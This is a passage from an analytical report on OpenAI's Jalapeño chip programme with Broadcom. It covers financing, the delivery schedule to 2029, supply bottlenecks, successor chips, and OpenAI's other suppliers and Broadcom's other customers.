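OpenAI was earning much less than that. In February 2026 its annualised revenue was $25 billion from a little over 2 gigawatts, or about $12 billion per gigawatt. Jalapeños should earn more than that average because they will only serve models, while part of OpenAI's existing capacity goes to research. If the first phase of 1.3 gigawatts costs $18 billion, yearly payments at 8.5% would be about $3.5 billion per gigawatt, which OpenAI could afford even at February's revenue per gigawatt. If it costs $50 billion, the payments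 would be about $9 billion per gigawatt even at 5.75%. That would take three-quarters of February's revenue per gigawatt before OpenAI had paid for buildings, electricity or staff.

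## The delivery schedule to 2029

OpenAI and Broadcom aimed to install the first racks by the end of 2026. As of early December, they did not appear to have announced an installation or a delay. On its September call, Broadcom gave investors figures of 1.3 gigawatts of OpenAI's chips for 2027 and more than 5 gigawatts for 2028. Its next results are due on 9 December, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Revenue Climbs 103% to $115.8 Billion; Broadcom AI Revenue Jumps 221%* (2026).

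### How the dates and volumes changed

| Date | Source | Schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 13 October 2025 | Joint announcement | First racks in the second half of 2026, all 10 GW by the end of 2029 |
| 11 December 2025 | Broadcom's investor call | Little in 2026, 10 GW between 2027 and 2029 |
| March 2026 | Broadcom's investor call | About 10 GW in 2027 for all of Broadcom's customers together |
| 3 June 2026 | Broadcom's investor call | Production in late 2026, a contractual commitment of 1.3 GW in 2027 |
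| 24 June 2026 | Unveiling of Jalapeño | First deployment by the end of 2026 |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | A limited number of systems in 2026 |
| 2 September 2026 | Broadcom's investor call | First chips shipped, 1.3 GW in 2027, over 5 GW in 2028 |

The companies have not officially moved the start date, but they have lowered expectations for 2026. The end of the year is the latest date that would still meet the target of the second half of 2026, though Altman had already named it in October 2025. The companies never said how many racks the first delivery would include, so installing a few racks in December would meet the target.

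Tan's June statement was the first to describe part of the 10 gigawatts as binding. According to Allmind's *AVGO Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, he said Broadcom had "a contractual commitment to deploy 1.3 gigawatts in 2027", which is 13% of the programme. He did not say which company would be in breach if the racks were late, or whether the commitment depended on Microsoft buying some of the chips, the condition The Information had reported in May. He mentioned orders from Meta and two smaller customers, but none from OpenAI.

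In September, Tan used looser language, calling the 1.3 gigawatts a "planned deployment" and saying Broadcom had "line of sight" to more than 5 gigawatts in 2028. "Line of sight" means Broadcom expects the business, which is weaker than having a contract for it.

### What remains for 2029

If both volumes hold, the remainder is

10 − 1.3 − 5 = 3.7 gigawatts

This is an upper limit, because Tan said "over" 5 gigawatts and the few systems planned for 2026 also count toward the total. OpenAI would install the most in 2028 and could slow down a little in 2029.

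The volumes fit Broadcom's financing plans. Its AI XPV Platform is meant to support more than 20 gigawatts for OpenAI and Anthropic through 2028. Tan's figures for Anthropic add up to 16 gigawatts, and OpenAI's 6.3 gigawatts bring the total to 22.3.

The 2029 target looks manageable only if installation goes well in 2027 and 2028. If OpenAI installed half the planned amount in those two years, it would have 3.15 gigawatts and would need another 6.85 in 2029 to reach 10, more than twice as much as in the previous two years combined.

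### Shipped, installed and serving users

After Broadcom ships a chip, Celestica has to mount it on a board and build the rack. The data centre's staff then have to connect the rack to power, cooling and the network, and test it before OpenAI can load a model and send it users' requests.

Broadcom's role may be smaller than the companies first planned. In October 2025, they said Broadcom would deploy whole racks. When an analyst asked in June 2026 about the split between racks and chips in Broadcom's business, Tan replied, "We only do chips." If that applies to its work for OpenAI, Broadcom will have shipped a gigawatt when it has shipped enough chips to fill a gigawatt of racks that other companies build.

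The first shipments of Jalapeño were probably samples. Tan said in September that Broadcom had shipped Jalapeño during the quarter ending 2 August. He mentioned "production shipments" of Google's new TPU in the same quarter, but did not use that phrase for Jalapeño. On 25 August, Shan and colleagues wrote that it would be some time before OpenAI had anything beyond engineering samples.

They expect production to rise gradually through 2027, with most of the year's output at the end. In June, Tan had agreed that 2027 shipments across Broadcom's customers would be weighted towards the second half.

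Broadcom's fiscal year matters for late deliveries because it ends around the start of November, so fiscal 2027 runs from November 2026 to October 2027. Tan did not say whether he meant fiscal or calendar years when he gave OpenAI's volumes. Later in the September call, while discussing all customers' gigawatts, he said, "we're talking about fiscal years", according to Statementdog.

An invented example shows how much the choice can change the count. Suppose Broadcom ships 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 gigawatts in the four quarters of calendar 2027, and each chip starts serving users three months after Broadcom ships it.

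| What one counts | Amount |
|---|---|
| Chips shipped in calendar 2027 | 1.3 GW |
| Chips shipped from January to October, within fiscal 2027 | 0.83 GW |
| Capacity serving users at the end of 2027 | 0.6 GW |

OpenAI could therefore receive everything it expected in 2027 and still have less than half of it working by the end of the year. The same pattern would make the 2028 target easier to reach. Although that target is nearly four times the 2027 volume, Broadcom would end 2027 shipping at a rate of 2.8 gigawatts a year, so it would have to raise that rate by about 80% to average 5 gigawatts in 2028.

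The deadline is the end of calendar 2029, about two months after Broadcom's fiscal 2029 ends. Chips shipped in those two months would probably arrive too late for OpenAI to install by the deadline anyway.

### Wafers, memory, substrates and buildings

A working rack needs all its parts, so the scarcest part limits how many racks can run. If OpenAI had enough wafers and memory for 5 gigawatts in 2028 but buildings for only 3, it could run only 3 gigawatts. Tan said each part might become the bottleneck at a different time.

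**Leading-edge wafers.** TSMC makes chips on silicon discs called wafers, which are 300 millimetres across and fit only about 60 dies the size of Jalapeño's main one. Five gigawatts would take about 4 million Jalapeños, or roughly 67,000 wafers even if every die worked. Nvidia's Rubin uses the same TSMC process, so OpenAI has to compete with much bigger buyers. The summary in Statementdog's *博通 (AVGO) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿* of Broadcom's December 2025 call reported no obvious bottleneck in TSMC's most advanced processes. By September 2026, Tan was listing leading-edge silicon among the constraints.

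Jalapeño's memory bandwidth matches that of six HBM4 stacks at the speed Shan and colleagues give, so 4 million chips would need about 24 million stacks. Nvidia and AMD are also buying HBM4, and a shortage would leave finished processors waiting for memory. The host computers also need ordinary memory, about 750,000 terabytes for 5 gigawatts. Tan pointed out that customers have to find this memory themselves, so the racks could be incomplete even if Broadcom delivers every chip on time.

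A substrate is a small layered board that sits beneath the processor and its memory and connects them to the main circuit board. A chip can't go into a tray without one. Broadcom is building its own substrate plant in Singapore and plans to start using it in fiscal 2027. Tan said the plant would relieve a key part of the bottleneck. When Jefferies analyst Blayne Curtis asked whether any customer had decided to use it, Tan did not answer that part of the question, so it is unclear how much the plant will help OpenAI.

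Lasers may also run short. Tan said demand for them was fast outgrowing the industry's supply, and Kawwas said Broadcom was more than tripling the capacity of its laser factories year on year. Jalapeño's racks use optical links only to connect to other racks, so a shortage would make it harder to build the full 2,048-chip systems, but OpenAI could still run models within single racks.

The schedule depends on having buildings with power, a constraint Tan calls "land, power and shell". The shell is the finished building before the computers go in. He said this was more than a big concern because it dictates when capacity becomes available. Chip factories can sometimes speed up an order, but a company short of a building in 2028 can do little about it that year. In June, Tan said customers were placing orders early partly because they had to line up power and grid connections as well as chips.

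If parts run short, Broadcom ships less and OpenAI pays less. But if buildings are late, Broadcom may already have shipped the chips, and someone has to pay for them while they sit in storage. A six-month wait at 5.75% interest would add about $500 million to the cost of an $18 billion first phase. The chips would also be six months older relative to competing chips when they went into use.

In June 2026, Tan said Broadcom had secured wafers and memory for 2026 and 2027 and was working to secure them for 2028 and 2029. In September, he said it had secured enough to meet its forecast for fiscal 2028. He did not say the same about 2029, when up to 3.7 gigawatts of OpenAI's chips would still be due.

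### Demand and Broadcom's own forecast

Tan says customers want about 30 gigawatts over fiscal 2027 and 2028, including 6.3 gigawatts for OpenAI, but Broadcom expects to ship less and bases its revenue forecast on the smaller amount. He said demand for 2027 exceeded the supply Broadcom had secured, but he also worried about whether customers could install the chips on time. "We can ship significantly more," he said, according to CRN. Broadcom examines each customer's sites and power before it includes an order in its forecast.

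OpenAI's yearly volumes therefore belong to the more optimistic count, and Broadcom has not published the lower figure it uses for OpenAI. Its revenue forecast of $345 billion for the two years gives a rough idea of the possible gap:

| Broadcom's revenue per gigawatt | Gigawatts that $345 billion would pay for | OpenAI's proportional share | Left for the rest of the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
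| $11.5 billion | 30 | 6.3 GW | 3.7 GW |
| $13.8 billion | 25 | 5.3 GW | 4.8 GW |
| $20 billion | 17 | 3.6 GW | 6.4 GW |
| $30 billion | 11.5 | 2.4 GW | 7.6 GW |

The first price is the midpoint of Rasgon's estimate, and the second is the reported cost of Jalapeño's first phase. The last two come from Tan, who said near the end of the September call that Broadcom's products were worth $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt. That range is hard to reconcile with his earlier answer to Rasgon that he expected deployments to be only "somewhat less" than 30 gigawatts. At $20 billion or more per gigawatt, the forecast revenue would cover at most a little over half of that capacity.

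The row for $13.8 billion is the most plausible for OpenAI because it uses the price reported for OpenAI's own chips. The table assumes that Broadcom would scale back every customer equally, but a customer with buildings ready would probably get its chips first.

### The second and third chips

In September, Tan said OpenAI's second chip was approaching tape-out and its third was in development. The companies do not appear to have announced the second chip's tape-out by early December.

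The 5 gigawatts planned for 2028 include both Jalapeño and its successor, and Broadcom has not said how much each will supply. If Jalapeño supplied all of it, later chips would make up only the 3.7 gigawatts left for 2029, or 37% of the programme. Their share would be 62% if Jalapeño supplied half of the 2028 total, and 87% if OpenAI stopped buying Jalapeño after 2027.

OpenAI taped out Jalapeño in November 2025, planned to first deploy it about 13 months later, and expects large volumes about two years after the tape-out. If the second chip taped out at the end of 2026 and kept the same pace, its first racks would arrive in early 2028 and large volumes around the end of that year, so Jalapeño would have to account for most of the 5 gigawatts.

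The successor could well move faster, because OpenAI now has kernels, a rack design and experienced suppliers to build on. Some of Jalapeño's delay may also come from funding and buildings rather than the chip. But OpenAI may have to revise the new chip after its first tape-out, as it did with Jalapeño. Tan told investors that Broadcom had consistently brought Google's TPUs to production without such revisions, but Google and Broadcom have worked together on those chips for a decade.

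The third chip has little time to contribute before the deadline. If OpenAI left the same 13 months between tape-outs, the third would go to the factory in early 2028. At Jalapeño's pace, the first racks would follow in early 2029 and large volumes in 2030. The chip could supply much of the capacity added in the programme's last year only if OpenAI shortened both the design period and the time needed to reach full production.

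If the second chip had problems, OpenAI could order more Jalapeños to stay on schedule. It would still deploy the planned gigawatts, but they would be worth less, because by 2029 a chip designed in 2025 would compete with accelerators several years newer. OpenAI would also need the right kind of wafers and memory, which suppliers allocate well in advance.

OpenAI may also be looking for a second manufacturer. On 9 September, Harrison Kim, who runs OpenAI's Korean business, told reporters in Seoul that the company had made good progress with Samsung on "joint production and research" for its next-generation chips. Kim gave no details, and Samsung declined to confirm anything about its customers, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says working with Samsung on next-generation chips, deepening cooperation* (2026). Tom's Hardware, in the headline of *OpenAI says its next-generation processors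 could be made at Samsung*, interprets the remark as a hint that OpenAI needs more chips than TSMC alone can provide.

By "joint production", Kim may have meant only memory, since Samsung probably already supplies Jalapeño's HBM4. If Samsung does make processors for OpenAI, they are more likely to be the third generation than the second, because engineers fit a design to one factory's process long before tape-out, and moving it to another would mean redoing much of the physical design.

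### Where the racks will go

In OpenAI's announcement of Jalapeño, Tan spoke of "gigawatt scale data centers with Microsoft and other partners beginning in 2026". Neither OpenAI nor Broadcom named the other partners or any location.

OpenAI already has a large data-centre project, Stargate, for which Samsung and SK Hynix signed letters of intent in 2025 to supply memory. OpenAI does not appear to have said whether Jalapeño will go into Stargate's buildings, so Stargate can't be counted as space for the Broadcom racks.

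The lack of named sites matters more for 2028 than for 2026. A few systems can fit in an existing data centre. Installing five gigawatts in a year would mean adding about 600 pairs of racks every week, and much of the building construction would need to be under way by early 2027. Tan says Broadcom checks its customers' sites, which suggests that OpenAI has shown Broadcom some plans, but outsiders can't compare those plans with building permits or grid connections until they know where the sites are.

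OpenAI has some flexibility, because a data centre with suitable power and cooling can house more than one kind of accelerator. If Jalapeño or its successor came late, OpenAI could put GPUs in the space and keep serving users. It would then need other buildings for the custom chips when they arrived, or have to wait until it was ready to remove the GPUs.

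## OpenAI's other chip suppliers and Broadcom's other customers

Broadcom's 10 gigawatts make up about a third of the AI hardware OpenAI has lined up. Nvidia's share is larger, and OpenAI's plans for Nvidia hardware have grown since it announced its custom chips. Broadcom expects to supply about twice as many gigawatts to Anthropic as to OpenAI in 2028.

### What OpenAI gets from other suppliers

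| Supply | Size | Use | Funding | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | About 12 GW through 2030, possibly 16 GW | Training and inference | OpenAI pays. Nvidia invests $30 billion in OpenAI and guarantees part of one lease | Older systems running, first capacity at the Ohio site due in 2028 |
| AMD | 6 GW | Chips suit both | OpenAI pays and has an option on AMD shares. Cloud companies host some of the chips | First racks running |
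| Cerebras | 0.75 GW through 2028, with an option on 1.25 GW more | Inference | OpenAI pays and has lent Cerebras $1 billion | At least one OpenAI model running |
| Amazon's Trainium chips | About 2 GW | Mostly services for Amazon's cloud customers | OpenAI pays. Amazon plans to invest $50 billion in OpenAI | Under contract since February 2026 |
| Nvidia servers in rented clouds | Overlaps with the Nvidia row | Training and inference | Cloud companies provide the servers and OpenAI pays rent | Running at Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |

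The Nvidia deal has changed the most. Under a September 2025 letter of intent, OpenAI planned to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, and Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI deployed each gigawatt. By early 2026, the investment had shrunk to a $30 billion stake, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). The hardware plans did not shrink. In August, Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* put OpenAI's existing and planned commitments at about 12 gigawatts, with room to grow to 16. Nvidia values the opportunity at roughly $600 billion through 2030.

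Much of this capacity will be at a former uranium-enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio, where OpenAI has agreed to lease about 8 gigawatts for 20 years. SB Energy, a developer that SoftBank and OpenAI invest in, will build and own the data centre. OpenAI (2026) expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028 and construction to last until 2032. Nvidia will back some of OpenAI's obligations on the first 4.25 gigawatts and has an option on the other 3.75, according to Nvidia (2026). Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) puts the guarantee at up to $105 billion.

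The guarantee covers parts of the lease and power payments and includes a residual-value commitment. It does not cover the chips, which Nvidia expects to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion each time OpenAI fills the first 4.25 gigawatts with a new generation. Nvidia denies that this is circular financing, saying that OpenAI will pay the lease. But the guarantee only matters if OpenAI can't pay, and Nvidia would then be covering the costs of a site it had secured to sell its own chips.

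AMD's programme is smaller but already has racks running. Under the October 2025 deal, OpenAI would deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, starting with 1 gigawatt in the second half of 2026, according to AMD. On 3 November 2026, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told investors that OpenAI was among the customers that had brought their first Helios racks online (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). Each rack holds 72 GPUs, and AMD designed it for both training and inference (AMD, 2026). Su did not say how much of the first gigawatt was running.

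Two weeks later, TensorWave, a cloud company that uses only AMD hardware, agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts for six years. It is the first provider the partners have named under the AMD deal, according to *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026), and it expects to finish the installation by early 2028. At the 2025 market price of $35 billion a gigawatt, the chips would cost about $16 billion. TensorWave raised $350 million in its June funding round, so it will probably have to borrow most of the money against OpenAI's promise to pay. AMD's venture arm has invested in TensorWave, another case of a chip company helping to fund a buyer of its chips.

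Cerebras makes processors the size of a whole silicon wafer, with large amounts of fast on-chip memory. In January 2026, it agreed to host 750 megawatts for OpenAI through 2028 to give users faster replies. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) reported a value of more than $10 billion, but The Energy Mag later put it at more than $20 billion. OpenAI lent Cerebras $1 billion to get started. OpenAI also has options on another 1.25 gigawatts through 2030 and warrants to buy Cerebras shares, according to Claw Times, which summarised Cerebras's stock-market filing.

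Jalapeño competes more directly with Cerebras than with Nvidia, because OpenAI wants both Jalapeño and Cerebras's processors for running models with fast replies, not for training. Codex-Spark, a coding model that OpenAI runs on Cerebras hardware, generates more than 1,000 tokens a second. An internal OpenAI model reached about 830 on Jalapeño, though the two models may differ greatly in size. If later custom chips match Cerebras's speed, OpenAI could let its options with Cerebras lapse.

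OpenAI is already a large customer for another company's custom chip, Amazon's Trainium. Its November 2025 agreement with Amazon, worth $38 billion over seven years, was for Nvidia servers, and Zuhair noted in *Amazon Enters a Mega-Deal With OpenAI* that it did not mention Trainium. In February 2026, the companies added $100 billion over eight years, and OpenAI committed to using about 2 gigawatts of Trainium. According to OpenAI (2026), Amazon will invest $15 billion at first and another $35 billion once certain conditions are met.

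In 2025 OpenAI also agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services and to develop 4.5 gigawatts of data centres with Oracle. Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave already run Nvidia systems for OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), so adding these agreements to the total would count any Nvidia chips in that capacity twice.

Without the rented clouds, the total is

12 (Nvidia) + 10 (Broadcom) + 6 (AMD) + 2 (Trainium) + 0.75 (Cerebras) = 30.75 gigawatts

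Nvidia accounts for 39% of the capacity in OpenAI's chip deals and Broadcom for 33%. If OpenAI takes up every option with Nvidia and Cerebras, the total rises to 36 gigawatts, with Nvidia at 44% and Broadcom at 28%. The total combines signed contracts with plans, and the deals run to different dates, so it is a better measure of OpenAI's intentions than of its obligations.

The published values of the Nvidia, Broadcom, Cerebras and expanded Trainium deals total about $900 billion, excluding AMD's chips. The suppliers are all relying on OpenAI's future revenue. If OpenAI had to cut back, it would probably protect the contracts with the heaviest penalties, and outsiders can't tell whether Broadcom's is among them.

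### Would the Broadcom chips free OpenAI from Nvidia?

With the Broadcom chips, Nvidia would supply about 39% of OpenAI's hardware, compared with about 72% if OpenAI bought the same 10 gigawatts from Nvidia instead. But OpenAI would still have more Nvidia hardware than it planned when it signed the Broadcom deal.

The arguments for the custom chips include lower cost and more bargaining power. Tan puts the cost of running OpenAI's models on Jalapeño at half that of a GPU. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, argues that credible alternatives let the company direct work to the best performance per dollar and "maintain pricing discipline" among its suppliers (Friar (2026), in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*). TechInsights agrees that Jalapeño gives OpenAI leverage over Nvidia.

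OpenAI can credibly threaten to replace Nvidia's chips with Jalapeño only for work that Jalapeño can do. OpenAI's February deal with Nvidia gives a rough measure of that share, because it assigns 3 gigawatts of Rubin systems to inference and 2 to training. Jalapeño could in principle do the inference work, or 60% of the total. But Broadcom plans to supply only 1.3 gigawatts of Jalapeño in 2027, so OpenAI will have much more leverage over Nvidia from 2028, if the larger deliveries arrive.

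This leverage hasn't yet visibly lowered Nvidia's prices. Nvidia's revenue estimate for the Ohio site works out to $35 billion to $47 billion a gigawatt, which is no lower than the market price before the Broadcom deal. The comparison is imperfect because the estimate may cover more equipment and a new GPU does more work per gigawatt. OpenAI may also have won better terms in other ways, such as the $30 billion investment and the Ohio guarantee.

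Nvidia granted the guarantee less than two months after OpenAI unveiled Jalapeño, on the condition that only Nvidia's accelerators go into the Ohio data centre. OpenAI has therefore committed itself to a site where it can't install its own chips, and that site has nearly as much capacity as the whole Broadcom programme. If Jalapeño's successors proved cheaper to run, OpenAI would need other buildings for them.

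Jalapeño's clearest limit as a substitute for Nvidia's GPUs is that OpenAI can't use it to train a frontier model from start to finish. AMD's GPUs are a better second source for that work, and they can also run models. OpenAI already has some of the GPUs working. A shortage at TSMC or the memory makers would affect Broadcom's chips as well as Nvidia's.

OpenAI may also stay on Nvidia hardware to run its existing models. Business customers usually choose a particular model and build their own software around it, as TechInsights points out, so OpenAI has to keep old models running on hardware that suits them. TechInsights expects OpenAI to put new or heavily used models on Jalapeño and leave many others on their current hardware. Moving old models would take less programming than it once did, since Codex can write many of the kernels. The stronger obstacle is that OpenAI may already have paid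 for the GPUs or signed long leases for them, in which case leaving them idle would save little more than electricity.

When OpenAI published Jalapeño's results, it wrote that it would "continue to widely deploy accelerators from NVIDIA and other partners" for both inference and training. Although Amazon has made its own AI chips for years, it is also adding 2 million Nvidia GPUs between late 2026 and mid-2028, according to Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026).

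The custom chips can therefore make OpenAI less dependent on Nvidia for inference, but they leave it almost as dependent for training. They also make it more dependent on Broadcom. Google has reduced its own dependence on Broadcom by giving part of its TPU work to MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer. According to Statementdog, Tan told investors that Broadcom was shipping its version of the newest TPU before MediaTek, even though MediaTek had started earlier. OpenAI does not appear to have a second design partner, so if Broadcom raised its prices or fell behind, OpenAI's quickest alternative would be to buy more GPUs.

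### Where OpenAI ranks among Broadcom's customers

Broadcom has six customers for custom accelerators. On the September 2026 call, Tan gave figures for four of them.

| Customer | Chip | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Google's TPU | 1 GW | 5 GW | 10 GW |
| OpenAI | Jalapeño and its successor | A few systems | 1.3 GW | Over 5 GW |
| Google | TPU | No figure in gigawatts | Tens of billions of dollars a year | Tens of billions of dollars a year |
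| Meta | Three generations of MTIA | Part of 3 GW | Part of 3 GW | Remainder of 3 GW |

Anthropic is on course to become Broadcom's largest customer in 2027 and remain so in 2028. According to Statementdog, Tan said OpenAI's volume would make it the second-largest in 2028, which would put it ahead of Google. This fits his other figures. Customers plan about 20 gigawatts for 2028, so Anthropic's 10 and OpenAI's 5 leave only about 5 for Google, Meta and two smaller customers combined.

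The ranking understates the size of Google's programme, because the chips Anthropic buys are also TPUs, which Google designs with Broadcom and uses for its own services. In 2028, two years after its first chip, OpenAI would rank first among customers buying chips of their own design, but Broadcom would still make far more TPUs than OpenAI chips.

Google also gives Broadcom its most secure business. In April 2026, Google extended their collaboration to 2031 in an agreement that covers networking and future generations of TPUs, according to SiliconANGLE. OpenAI's plan with Broadcom ends in 2029, and Tan has described only the 1.3 gigawatts for 2027 as a contractual commitment.

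Together, OpenAI and Anthropic account for about 21 of the 30 gigawatts that customers plan for 2027 and 2028, or 71%. If both companies took only half of their planned chips in 2028, that year's total would fall from 20 gigawatts to 12.5. If all the other customers halved their plans instead, it would fall to 17.5.

Unlike Google and Meta, which have large advertising profits, the two laboratories depend on investors and lenders until their revenue catches up with their spending. Nvidia gives the same reason for backing the Ohio lease, saying that many frontier laboratories are growing faster than their balance sheets and credit records can support. The two largest suppliers of AI accelerators thus have to strengthen the credit of customers they rely on.

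Tan argues that Broadcom could hardly avoid depending on the few companies that develop leading models, because most of the demand for AI computing comes from them. His description of demand is fair, but it doesn't follow that all of them will be able to pay.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts with other suppliers also make Broadcom's sales less certain. According to Amazon, Anthropic has arranged up to 5 gigawatts on Amazon's cloud, including Trainium chips. Anthropic has also arranged up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs. If demand fell short of expectations, both laboratories could choose which supplier to cut. In a shortage, Broadcom could choose which customer to supply first, and it might not choose OpenAI. Anthropic is the larger customer and has already arranged two rounds of financing for its chips, while OpenAI has yet to announce its first.

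### How earlier in-house chips fared

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all started making AI chips before OpenAI did. Only Google and Amazon have clearly reached large volume, though Meta has firm plans to.

Google installed its first TPU in 2015. It had enough work for the chips from the start because services such as search and translation already used AI models. Like Jalapeño, the first TPU could run models but not train them. Google added training with the second generation two years later and has kept improving the chips with Broadcom since. In the summer of 2026, Broadcom was delivering the seventh generation in high volume to Google and Anthropic.

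Amazon took longer to find a large user. It announced an inference chip, Inferentia, in 2018 and Trainium in 2020, but cloud customers could keep their existing software by choosing Nvidia's GPUs instead. After the February 2026 deal with OpenAI, Amazon disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million Trainium chips, according to DEV Community's *AWS Commits 2 Gigawatts of Trainium Capacity to OpenAI*. More than a million of them were second-generation chips running Anthropic's Claude.

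Microsoft unveiled its Maia 100 chip in November 2023 but continued to rely mainly on Nvidia. In June 2025, The Information reported that Maia's successor had been delayed until 2026 because of design changes, too few staff and high turnover. Microsoft launched the successor in January 2026. It was late even though Microsoft had money, data centres and plenty of AI work.

Meta finished designing an inference chip but abandoned it in 2022 after it did badly in a small trial, then ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs, Reuters reported in 2025. Meta later succeeded with a more limited task, using its MTIA chips to choose which posts and advertisements to show people. Broadcom expected production shipments of a newer MTIA chip, for inference and recommendations, between August and October 2026. The 3 gigawatts that Meta plans through 2028 are less than half of OpenAI's 6.3, although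 Meta began years earlier.

OpenAI plans to reach large-scale chip production faster than Amazon or Meta. It expects about a million Jalapeño chips by the end of 2027, roughly four years after it hired Ho to lead its hardware work. Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium chips are a useful comparison for manufacturing scale but not for computing power, because the chips differ so much.

OpenAI has some advantages that the earlier programmes lacked. ChatGPT and Codex give it a huge amount of suitable work from the first day, so unlike Amazon, it does not have to persuade cloud customers to switch. Its chip designers and Broadcom also had long experience with TPUs. However, OpenAI is at a financial disadvantage because it has to keep lenders confident throughout, while Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta could cover the cost of a failed chip or a year's delay with profits from other businesses.

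Jalapeño has avoided some of the problems that delayed Maia, since OpenAI had working chips within months of tape-out. It has not yet passed the stage at which Meta's inference chip failed. Laboratory tests show that Jalapeño runs models quickly and accurately, but as of early December 2026, OpenAI had not reported any results from using it to serve customers.
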